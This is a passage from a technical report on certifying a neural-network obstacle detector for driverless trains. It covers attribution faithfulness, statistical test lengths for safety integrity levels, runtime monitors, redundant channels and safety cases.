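More recent evidence is mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions for 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP and integrated gradients gave each feature an importance score using probes, which are simple models that read these features. The experimenters then altered the features inside the language model and compared the effects with the scores. For both methods, the correlation between scores and effects was 0.256 with a linear probe and about 0.28 with a neural one. Both correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

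Neither method significantly predicted whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output. The plain weights of the linear probe did, with a correlation of 0.41. When the experimenters altered the features throughout the text rather than at its last token, the correlations fell, and those for the neural probe were no longer significant. A camera network may behave differently from a language model, but a supplier that submits SHAP values should at least show that they are accurate for its own detector.

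It is not obvious how to show this, because researchers measure faithfulness in ways that can disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several tests. One removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the output drops, another keeps only those features, and a third checks whether the credits add up to the change in output. In the example with two identical features, credits of (2, 0) and (1, 1) both pass the third test, although only one pair describes the formula.

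Removing parts of an image can also make the network reach the same answer through different internal computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares the network's internal computation on the altered and original images, and uses a black image to check whether evidence for an object can arise without any content. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a more basic result, that under very general assumptions a large positive attribution does not establish that a feature matters to the prediction. It also describes researchers who fine-tuned a model to make its heat maps unreliable. An assessor should therefore be able to generate the maps independently, and should see the method pass a weight-randomisation test on this detector before relying on them.

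### Uses of explanations on the train

An unreliable explanation can still be useful if someone checks what it suggests. If the heat maps concentrate on orange vests, the supplier can film people in grey coats and count how many the detector misses. Suppose it misses 4 of 200 people in vests and 40 of 200 in coats. Those counts are then the evidence that the detector relies on a spurious cue, whether or not the maps were accurate in detail.

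Explanations can direct further tests in the same way. If the maps for many false alarms highlight shadows, the supplier knows to collect more images with low sun. Assurance guidance from the University of York calls this "explain to correct", because developers may need to know why a network misclassified an image before they can fix the error. It also includes "explain to justify", for cases where an assessor or regulator wants a reason for a particular decision.

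After an accident, investigators can reproduce the network's mistake by feeding it the recorded images again, since the weights are fixed. They can brighten the person's coat or erase a mast to find out what caused the mistake. ISO/IEC point out that this requires recording the inputs, which may otherwise be lost. Storage is a small problem, since the last ten minutes of 224 by 224 pixel images at ten a second take up about 0.9 gigabytes uncompressed.

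Explanations come too late for the decision to brake, but they may also help a remote operator decide whether a stopped train can continue. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who does not know about black ice and takes control because the automated car seems needlessly cautious. An explanation could have prevented this. But explanations can also mislead, and the draft of TS 6254 includes confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion in its headings on limitations. If the map highlights a bush, the operator may dismiss the stop as a false alarm and overlook a child behind the bush. A supplier who relies on the operator to interpret explanations has to include such errors in the hazard analysis.

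### Why explanations cannot bound a failure rate

A SIL limits dangerous failures per hour, while a local explanation covers only one output for one image. Even 10,000 sensible heat maps of people the detector found would not show how many people it misses. When it misses a person, the network's output is "clear", and the heat map may show no sign of the error.

Only a count of failures on representative scenes can supply the failure rate, so explanations, like robustness certificates, cannot replace that count. ISO/IEC derive the size of the test database from target failure rates and confidence intervals. Explanations can help to choose the scenes, and they can appear beside the test results in a safety case.

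A complete explanation would be stronger evidence. An engineer can calculate the error of the two-coefficient brake formula at every speed. An attribution method only ranks influences, and nobody can calculate from that ranking when the detector will fail. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully in the long term, now focuses more on research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

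### Models that are interpretable by design

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation today is to use a model that people can understand directly, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. They argue that post hoc methods produce a representation of the model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. As a precedent, they cite an expert system for railway interlocking that Klein and colleagues presented in 1991. An interlocking prevents signals and points from giving two trains conflicting routes. The rules take forms such as "clear this signal only if the points are locked and the track ahead is empty", and an assessor can check each one.

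The precedent is good for decisions, but less so for perception. An interlocking starts from facts such as the position of the points, and railway engineers already know the rules, whereas the detector starts from colour values, for which nobody has such rules. A decision tree could test whether a certain pixel is brighter than a certain value, but the result would mean something different as soon as the person moved slightly. ISO/IEC note that even decision trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. The draft of TS 6254 excludes most structures with millions of parameters from intrinsic interpretability, even when every parameter can be inspected.

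Interpretable models may also perform worse. ISO/IEC accept that a high level of explainability sometimes comes with lower-quality decisions, because an explanation of reasonable size limits how much information the model can use. This is a general observation without figures for obstacle detection, but the harm could be serious. If an interpretable detector missed 5 people in 100 and a neural network missed 1 under the same conditions, passengers and people on the track would be worse off with the interpretable detector.

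The train's conventional brake controller is already readable, so only the neural network used for perception remains unexplained. The supplier could build the best interpretable detector it can and test it against the neural network on the same images. If the two missed about the same number of people in every hazardous scenario, there would be little reason to use the neural network in a safety function.

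## How much testing would a safety target require?

The supplier of the train detector still needs a count of dangerous failures on representative scenes. The best possible count is zero, but how strongly that supports a safety claim depends on the length of the test.

### The bound from a test without failures

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. If the rate were above 3/T, a failure-free run of T hours would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so such a run gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. The 99% bound is about 4.6/T. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/T.

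The same reasoning applies to a function that acts on demand. If it fails on each call with probability p, the probability of n failure-free calls is (1 − p)ⁿ, so n failure-free calls show that p is below about 3/n.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the hours and calls required for each safety integrity level (SIL). The fleet column below assumes 100 trains with identical detectors, each running 5,000 hours a year.

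| Level | Failure-free hours | Years for one system running non-stop | Years for the fleet | Failure-free calls (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 | 0.6 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 | 6 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 | 60 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 | 600 | 30,000 |

These figures are for the upper limit of each level, which is the easiest claim to support. The fleet could support a SIL 1 claim in about seven months. A SIL 2 claim would take six years, and the supplier could not retrain the network in that time. The operator would need 10,000 trains to support a SIL 4 claim in six years.

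The trains also cannot depend on the detector during the test, because the test has to establish whether the detector is safe. Drivers would have to stay in the cab while the supplier recorded what the detector would have done.

### Why the mode of operation matters

A relief valve has to open at most once a year, so waiting for 300 real demands would take at least 300 years. But a tester can raise the pressure on purpose. At ten minutes per test, 300 tests take 50 hours, and 30,000 take about seven months of continuous testing.

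A fly-by-wire system runs continuously, so testers can't save time by skipping idle periods. In the 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. If it processes ten inputs a second and each test takes as long as real operation, the expected test time is 1.14 million years. If it received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, the expected time would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli add that slow systems usually need longer to process each input, so the actual time saved is smaller.

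The train detector's target is a failure rate per hour, but the detector can fail dangerously only when something is on the track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) defines the hazard for driverless freight trains as the detector signalling "no obstacle" when one is present. If each passenger train in the example meets ten obstacles a year, or one every 500 hours, the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour allows the detector to miss one obstacle in 2,000. Detecting the obstacle in 6,000 encounters without a miss would support the claim that the detector meets this limit. Staging those encounters on a test track at 20 a day would take 300 days. At the same rate, SIL 3 would take 60,000 encounters and about eight years, and SIL 4 would take 600,000 and 82 years.

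A better fence that halved the number of obstacles would also halve the number of tests needed. Staged encounters count as tests only if they resemble real ones.

### From wrong images to missed obstacles

The best accuracy that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare with the SILs is 99%, which at ten images a second means 360 wrong images an hour. These are not 360 dangerous failures, though the rate looks hopeless for a function that may fail at most once in 100,000 hours.

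Nearly all the images show a clear track, where an error is a false alarm. Suppose a train encounters ten obstacles a year and the detector gets ten images of each while the train can still stop. Then only 100 of the 180 million images the train processes each year show an obstacle in time to stop. A detector that always reported a clear track would be 99.99994% accurate in service but would miss every obstacle. The supplier therefore has to measure misses on images that contain obstacles.

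A single miss is not enough to cause a collision either. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. The software that follows objects from image to image loses the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. In simulated car-following, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

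Long gaps are common because errors in consecutive images are correlated. The train moves only 2.2 metres between images, so the network gets almost the same input and tends to repeat its mistake. The table shows the effect of this correlation for a detector that misses 1% of images containing people.

| How the misses are distributed | People missed in all ten images | Dangerous failures per hour |
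|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 1 in 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| The network never detects one person in 1,000; the other misses are scattered | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The network never detects one person in 100, and detects everyone else in every image | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

A detector with the same accuracy could far exceed the requirements of SIL 4 or fail to meet those of SIL 1. The first row is unrealistic because a person in a grey coat at dusk is just as hard to recognise a tenth of a second later. To meet SIL 4, the network could consistently miss at most one person in 200,000, which is implausible for a network that misses 1% of the images.

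*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows what a supplier must know to convert one figure into the other. It criticises an earlier safety case template for giving no argument that connects two of its sample claims, one about the vehicle (at most 89 crashes per million miles) and one about the network (87% of traffic lights detected). The paper's own method multiplies rates that a supplier can estimate separately. For the train, these would be how often obstacles appear in each kind of light and weather, and how often the detector then misses one for so long that the train cannot stop. The supplier also has to work out how many images the detector would process in that time at each speed. The calculation assumes that the camera, the controller and the brake work as designed.

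The driving situation alone may not reduce the risk by much. Using motorway recordings, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that 19.9% of severe perception errors can become vehicle failures. This reduces the risk by a factor of about five, which is less than the factor of ten between neighbouring SILs.

### What breaks the arithmetic

IEC 61508-7 has an annex on using statistics to evaluate existing software. Ladkin and Littlewood consider it sparse and sometimes misleading, and report that many developers just want to "put in the numbers" from their service records. In one of their examples, an operating system is offered for SIL 3 with about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the number required. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, and the same long sequence of inputs will hardly ever recur, so the hours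 are weak evidence of how it will behave in its next use.

In this respect the train detector is easier to test. It processes each image without any memory of earlier ones, so testers can treat every encounter as a separate trial. The other conditions are harder to meet:

- The test conditions must match those in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist on an identical distribution of inputs, because one rare input that is absent from the test can cause every failure in service. New lamps along the line are enough to break this condition.
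- The trials must be independent. Three hundred encounters with the same dummy on the same afternoon are worth little more than one.
- The failure rate must stay constant, which requires fixed weights. Retraining therefore starts the count again.
- Someone must notice every failure. If the detector misses a trespasser who steps aside in time, nothing happens and the log shows another clean hour.

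Tests can also miss hidden dependencies. In one assessment that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, the developer was sure that the software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Similarly, a detector that had learned to recognise orange vests instead of people could pass thousands of staged encounters if everyone in them wore a vest.

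### The classic limits

Butler and Finelli also examined whether redundancy could shorten the test. Suppose three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. If their failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 inputs in 10¹². But testers would have to show that the failures are independent, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

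Gleirscher and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and conclude that a single learned channel cannot meet it. They propose three modules, each pairing a neural network with conventional image processing, and calculate that the combination would meet the limit on low-speed freight trains. The result depends on the channels failing independently, which they propose to check with a statistical test. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of obstacles. If they fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle in one of every 10,000 encounters, but confirming such a low rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, as many as testing the pair directly. Independence is also doubtful, because a dark figure at dusk is hard for any camera-based method to detect.

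Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which combine a belief held before the test with the test result. An observer with no prior belief who sees t hours without failure should expect a 50% chance of another t failure-free hours. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer must have been nearly that confident before the test.

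These limits also apply to conventional systems. Nobody tests a conventional SIL 4 interlocking for 34,000 years either. Assessors accept it because its developers used the prescribed techniques, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained 20 years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that there was still no agreement on what using those techniques proves about the failure rate. Testing is limited in the same way for the train detector, which also has less evidence of other kinds to support it.

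In the later article they also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. Fast computers now make very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct. For the train, the supplier would have to show that simulated people in simulated rain are as hard to recognise as real ones.

### Adding evidence from before the test

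*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian method for assessors who can justify only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a system meets an ambitious design goal. Many probability distributions fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. When a test produces no failures, that distribution puts the remaining 10% of the probability at the limit the supplier wants to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one.

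The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A Bayesian calculation requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million with only 10% confidence.

The same calculation works for the train. Let θ be the prior confidence that the detector is far better than the limit λ. The odds in its favour start at θ to 1 − θ, and T clean hours multiply them by about e^(λT). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the necessary time is

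T = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / λ.

| Prior confidence | Failure-free years for SIL 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 590 |
| 50% | 340 |
| 90% | 85 |
| 95% | None |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing to a quarter, which is still 85 years. At 95%, the prior evidence already provides all the confidence required, so the result depends on whether that evidence is sound. Zhao and colleagues derive theirs largely from simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor, that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

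A supplier could also cite its past projects as evidence. If all ten of its earlier projects succeeded, the formula in Littlewood and Strigini gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will too. But someone would first have to show that the ten earlier detectors met their targets and that the new one is similar enough to count as the same kind of product.

The method can carry evidence over to a retrained network, but the network still needs further testing. After 69 million clean miles with one version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million.

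Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing before service cannot demonstrate the reliability that avionics needs. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, he argues that one can still limit the expected number of accidents by taking into account external protection and the correction of faults once they appear. This argument suits conventional software better than a neural network, where correcting one fault requires retraining, which may create others.

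Robustness results can also contribute if the supplier knows the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs. A robustness certificate does not include these frequencies. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines robustness results with the operational profile into a measure similar to the probability of failure on demand, and *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses such a model to support a safety case. But the profile is hard to estimate for camera images, because nobody can list all the kinds of scene.

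Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, combine test results with what can go wrong in operation. In their example, a network may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, with 99.99% confidence. To show this in a test with 100,000 images, it must miss fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, and the supplier assumes that each wrong label hides a miss, it must miss fewer than 64. Kläs and colleagues also count every image from outside the intended conditions as a failure.

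For the train, this limits the miss rate the supplier can claim, however much it tests. If one encounter in 2,000 happens in dense fog, outside the operational design domain (ODD), and nothing stops the train from running there, the supplier cannot claim a miss rate below one in 2,000. With ten obstacles a year, that rate alone uses up the entire SIL 2 allowance. A fog sensor that reliably stopped the train could lower the claimable miss rate more than years of further tests.

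### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 specifies

The AI committee and its sister committee for software engineering have written a technical specification on testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025). It contains requirements and guidance for applying the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. Testers first identify the system's risks and then choose suitable practices and techniques. The document covers data quality tests, model tests and measures of test coverage, and an annex gives an example risk assessment. The specification's binding references are to the parts of the 29119 series on test processes and test documentation.

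An assessor can therefore use it to check whether the supplier planned the tests around the risks and recorded them properly. Neither its scope nor its list of contents mentions a failure rate, a sample size or a SIL. TR 5469 does link the size of the test database to target failure rates, but only as advice.

Full test coverage does not show that a detector meets a safety target. The supplier could test one encounter for each of the 216 combinations of distance, light, posture, clothing and weather, and report full coverage. If the detector passed them all, and the combinations were equally common on the railway, the result would show only that it misses fewer than about 1.4% of obstacles. With ten obstacles a year, even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires it to miss fewer than 0.5%.

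## Can a simpler monitor carry the safety claim?

If testing cannot show that a network fails rarely enough, the supplier can try to design the train so that its safety does not depend on the network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 favours an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI. Such an architecture usually includes a monitor, a simpler and mostly conventional component that checks the learned one and intervenes when something goes wrong. An assessor can examine a conventional monitor under IEC 61508 in the ordinary way.

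### Three architectures in TR 5469

ISO/IEC describe three designs, which a supplier can combine. In one, a monitor checks the network's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and when it detects a problem it switches to a fallback, which either is a simpler controller or cuts the power. The monitor and the fallback have to meet the safety requirement, so they are the parts that need certifying. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) makes this argument for cars, where developers could build such a "safe track" by conventional methods and have it certified.

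Another design uses a supervision function, or safety cage, to keep the network's commands within safe limits. Fixed limits work badly for a heavy machine, which does not respond at once, so the limits have to depend on its current state. Suppose a network controlled the train's throttle. With deceleration a and distance d to the next stopping point, the train can still stop as long as its speed v satisfies

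v² ≤ 2ad.

A conventional supervisor that brakes before v² reaches 2ad keeps the train safe whatever the network commands. Because the supervisor alone meets the safety requirement, the network needs no certificate. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits can be so tight that the network ends up imitating the limiter, which removes the reason for using a network.

The remaining design runs several learned components in parallel and combines their answers by vote. The voter is simple to certify, but it cannot determine which answer is right, so the learned components must still meet the safety requirement together.

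Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that a monitor sufficiently independent of the learned component takes over the safety integrity level (SIL) originally assigned to that component, which then counts as not safety-related. If the design uses redundant learned components instead, each may have to keep the original SIL for systematic failures.

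### The RISE battery study

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues at RISE, a Swedish research institute, applied the monitor pattern to a car battery. Their learned component estimates the battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the charger may then overcharge the battery. An overcharged battery can release gas into the passenger compartment or go into thermal runaway, in which it heats itself uncontrollably. The proposed monitor uses voltage and temperature, and can block the learned component's estimate before either happens.

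In the assessment, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers the monitor, the ordinary electronics and any preprocessing that is not learned. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, covers the network and the AI system around it. Skoglund and colleagues recommend the safety cage as the boundary between the two documents.

The network did not lose all its safety duties. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, and Skoglund and colleagues assigned the measures against them to either the monitor or the network. Three concerns remained on the network's side:

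- detecting, during operation, an estimate that oscillates or stays stuck at a plausible value;
- finding stuck values and constant offsets by feeding in test patterns with known answers;
- responding correctly to sensor readings that are out of range.

The supplier also still has to show that the training data are representative and that they remain valid in service.

Skoglund and colleagues tested how an existing recurrent network reacts to faulty inputs, using data from a lithium-ion cell at 25°C. The network bases each estimate on the preceding 300 measurements. The software scales each input to between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. In each run, they forced one bit of one input to 0 or 1 for an entire discharge, then compared the estimates with those from clean data. They left out the first two bits because faults there could have crashed the program. With 62 bits, three inputs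 and two kinds of fault, they had 372 combinations.

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least, so an engineer could not have predicted the effect from the size of the input error. Some faults stayed hidden for much of the discharge. For example, forcing bit 11 of the voltage to 1 had a significant influence only below about 44% charge. That bit is already 1 until the scaled voltage falls below 0.5, so the fault changes nothing before then. Below 0.5, the fault changes the reading, for example from 0.4 to 1.6.

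A range check would catch 1.6, since no valid input exceeds 1. A bit stuck at 0 can be harder to catch. Forcing bit 3 to 0 turns the same reading into nearly zero, which is within range and looks like an empty battery.

These results show why the network needs protection, but not that the monitor provides it, because Skoglund and colleagues left evaluating the monitor to future work. Overfilling happens during charging, but their training data contained only discharge cycles. They consider the results illustrative for charging too.

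### Can the monitor catch every dangerous failure?

According to Skoglund and colleagues, the network in this pattern keeps some of the safety requirements if it can fail in any way that the monitor cannot counteract. For a safety function, only dangerous failure modes matter. The monitor also has to act in time. If the train were travelling at 80 km/h and the monitor detected a missed person 100 metres ahead, the train would still hit the person at about 62 km/h under full braking.

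The battery comes close to meeting the condition because the monitor can use a physical limit. A typical lithium-ion cell is full at about 4.2 volts, so a monitor that disconnects the charger at that voltage prevents overcharging without needing an estimate of the charge. It would not correct an estimate of 30% when the true value is 10%, but that error is more likely to strand the driver than to start a fire. The main weakness is the voltage sensor. If the monitor and the network share a sensor that reads too low, both fail. A second sensor would solve this, and an assessor can check the setup with conventional methods.

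The train detector has no comparable limit. Its output is either "obstacle" or "clear", and "clear" is nearly always correct, so there is no forbidden range. To identify a wrong "clear", the monitor has to detect the obstacle, which is the original task. A conventional monitor can detect a frozen camera, an overexposed image or a network that has stopped responding, but not a person in a grey coat whom the network failed to detect in a sharp image.

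A laser scanner (lidar) could make the monitor's task easier. It measures distances, so the monitor would only need to detect that something is in a space that should be empty. Beams 0.1 degrees apart are 47 centimetres apart at 270 metres, where a person 50 centimetres wide and 1.8 metres tall reflects about four of them. At 73 metres, the distance needed to stop from 40 km/h, the same person reflects about 55. Such a monitor might carry the safety claim for a slow train, but hardly for one at 80 km/h.

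The monitor would also need the track's location. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the driverless regional train of the safe.trAIn research project as its case study. In that train, a neural network finds the track in the camera images. A monitor that relied on this network would itself contain a learned component, so the supplier would need an alternative such as a stored map.

The lidar would also trigger unnecessary stops for bushes and plastic bags, and the operator might want the network to cancel those stops. But the network could then also cancel a necessary stop, so it would again have to meet the safety requirement.

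### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector can reveal drift. It can also serve as a safety measure, because tests provide little evidence of how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car for pedestrians. SMIRK's safety cage rejects images unlike the training data and prompts the driver to take over. A driverless train would have to slow down or stop instead.

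An unfamiliar image does not necessarily show a dangerous scene. Lin and Dutta (2025) make this objection in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* and propose predicting the danger directly. Their monitor forecasts the vehicle's path and checks whether it will violate a formal safety rule, for instance by hitting an obstacle. On rails the path is easy to forecast, but the monitor still depends on the obstacle being detected. Dangerous scenes can also look familiar. A person in a grey coat at dusk may not look unusual if the training data contain many dusk scenes and many people.

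False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. Researchers often compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. At ten images a second, a train's detector set to this threshold would reject 1,800 familiar images an hour. Even one false rejection per million images would cause a false alarm every 28 hours, or about 180 a year for a train that runs 5,000 hours annually. The supplier could require several rejections in a row before an alarm, but every extra image adds 2.2 metres to the stopping distance.

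### Monitors from formal rules

A monitor can also check the network's output against a rule written in a formal language. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested such a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. A tool turned the rule into a program that needed less than 0.1% of the network's computing time.

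| Scenarios | Network failures | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary | Network 99% reliable | No false alarms |
| 100 with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians | 31 | 29 detected, 2 missed |

The detection rate is 93.5%, but with only 31 failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% per scenario for false alarms. That limit is too imprecise for a train, which goes through far more than 100 ordinary scenes in a year. The experiment also favoured the monitor, because it counted failures by the same rule the monitor enforced.

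In both missed cases, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a rule that no real pedestrian may be classified as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a monitor on the road has no such record.

The original rule has a similar gap, because it applies only after the network has classified something as a pedestrian. The monitor can detect when a person disappears from the output or the confidence fluctuates, but it has nothing to compare if the train detector never recognises the person. It therefore catches scattered misses, which are often harmless, but not the persistent misses that cause collisions.

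Yang and Wang propose combining a network responsible for a function at ASIL D, the strictest automotive integrity level, with a monitor at ASIL B. But under ISO 26262, if a D requirement is split between two components and one is assigned B, the other must also meet B, so the network would still need its own safety evidence.

### Learned monitors

ISO/IEC allow the monitor to use AI if the supplier can justify its independence from the main network. One of their examples is a simpler second network that learns to predict whether the main network's output is trustworthy. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* evaluates a learned monitor by weighing the safety it adds against the availability it takes away, since a monitor that always stopped the vehicle would keep it safe but make it unusable.

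If the supplier relies on a learned monitor to apply the brake, the monitor takes over the SIL. The supplier then has to prove that the monitor, now at usage level A1, belongs in Class II. This is easier than certifying the detector only if the monitor has so few inputs that a verifier can cover their entire range. A monitor that received only the train's speed and the detector's confidence might qualify, but it would have no independent information about a person the detector had missed. If it also received the camera image, it could have that information, but it would be as hard to verify as the detector.

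### When redundant channels fail together

Redundant channels avoid the need for a simple monitor, but their benefit depends on how often they fail together. The freight train design by Gleirscher and colleagues has three modules with two channels each. In their example, every channel misses 4% of obstacles, and the train meets an obstacle or receives degraded images twice a day. If the channels fail independently, both channels of a module miss 0.04² = 0.16% of obstacles, and all six miss the same obstacle about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour, far below the limit of 10⁻⁷.

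Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects every channel, such as a dark figure at dusk, and that the other misses are independent. If p is the miss rate of one channel, the probability that two channels miss the same obstacle is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both channels miss | Improvement over one channel | All six channels miss, per hour |
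|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 625 | 25 times | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 1 in 508 | 20 times | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1 in 189 | 7.6 times | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 1 in 49 | 2 times | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

A common cause behind 1% of misses hardly affects a pair of channels, but it makes the six-channel system about 100,000 times worse, so it no longer meets even SIL 1. Adding channels does not help, because the improvement over a single channel can never exceed 1/β. With β at 10%, even a hundred channels would be at most ten times better than one.

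ISO/IEC advise making the channels diverse, for example by using different development teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. Two networks trained on the same images of people in orange vests would probably both miss the person in the grey coat. A camera and a lidar share fewer weaknesses, although dense fog impairs both.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence by comparing the pixels each channel bases its answers on. But two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same people. Gleirscher and colleagues also point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, whereas a trained network's errors are systematic.

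Counting joint misses would give more direct evidence. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the six channels could share at most about 3 in 100,000 of their misses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 100,000 misses by one channel, none shared by all six. At a miss rate of 4%, the supplier would need 2.5 million encounters with obstacles to collect that many misses. ISO/IEC suggest using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure, and only simulation could practically provide that many encounters.

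## How does guidance become a safety argument that can be checked?

The supplier of the train detector now has several kinds of evidence, including process records, robustness results, explanations and staged tests. None of them justifies a certificate alone. To judge whether they do together, an assessor needs a safety case, which is a written account of how each piece of evidence bears on safety.

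### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. An argument breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Many industries draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a symbol for each element:

| Element | Symbol | Example from the train |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The detector recognises people on the track in time for the train to stop |
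| Strategy (a step in the argument) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for day, dusk and night |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | The report on the staged encounters |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The operational design domain (ODD) |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Each train meets at most ten obstacles a year |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason why three kinds of light are enough |

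A diamond under a goal marks a claim that still needs support. The notation makes gaps easier to find, but it does not prevent bad reasoning. For example, the strategy in the table leaves out rain, and the diagram would not show that omission.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is an International Standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases, and it applies to every industry. It requires a case to contain claims, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It sets no requirements for their quality, so a case for a dangerous detector could conform to it.

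### ExamAI's argument against graded lists

IEC 61508-3 also relies on an argument, but leaves it implicit: software developed with the techniques listed for safety integrity level (SIL) 3 is good enough for a SIL 3 function. A committee could extend this approach to machine learning by adding tables of AI techniques graded by SIL. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue against this in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, which reports on the German project ExamAI.

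The new techniques would have to be as effective as the old ones at the same SIL. But nobody knows how effective the old ones are, because the standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic. If the committee used those targets instead, AI would miss them. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common classification models at between one in ten and one in a thousand, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 calls. That comparison mixes errors per input with failures per call, but the objection about effectiveness does not depend on it.

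More basically, they complain that an auditor can check whether the supplier did everything on a list, but not why doing so makes the product safe, because the list leaves out the reasoning of the committee that wrote it. If one of the committee's assumptions stops being true, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple, the supplier can complete the list and still have an unsafe product.

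Adler and Klaes would therefore replace the tables with an assurance case for each product. The supplier would first show that conventional software could hardly do the job and that the design limits the consequences of the model's failures. It would then argue that it had reduced the probability of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining probability met a target. Lists would still be useful, because the work done under a standard becomes evidence in the case.

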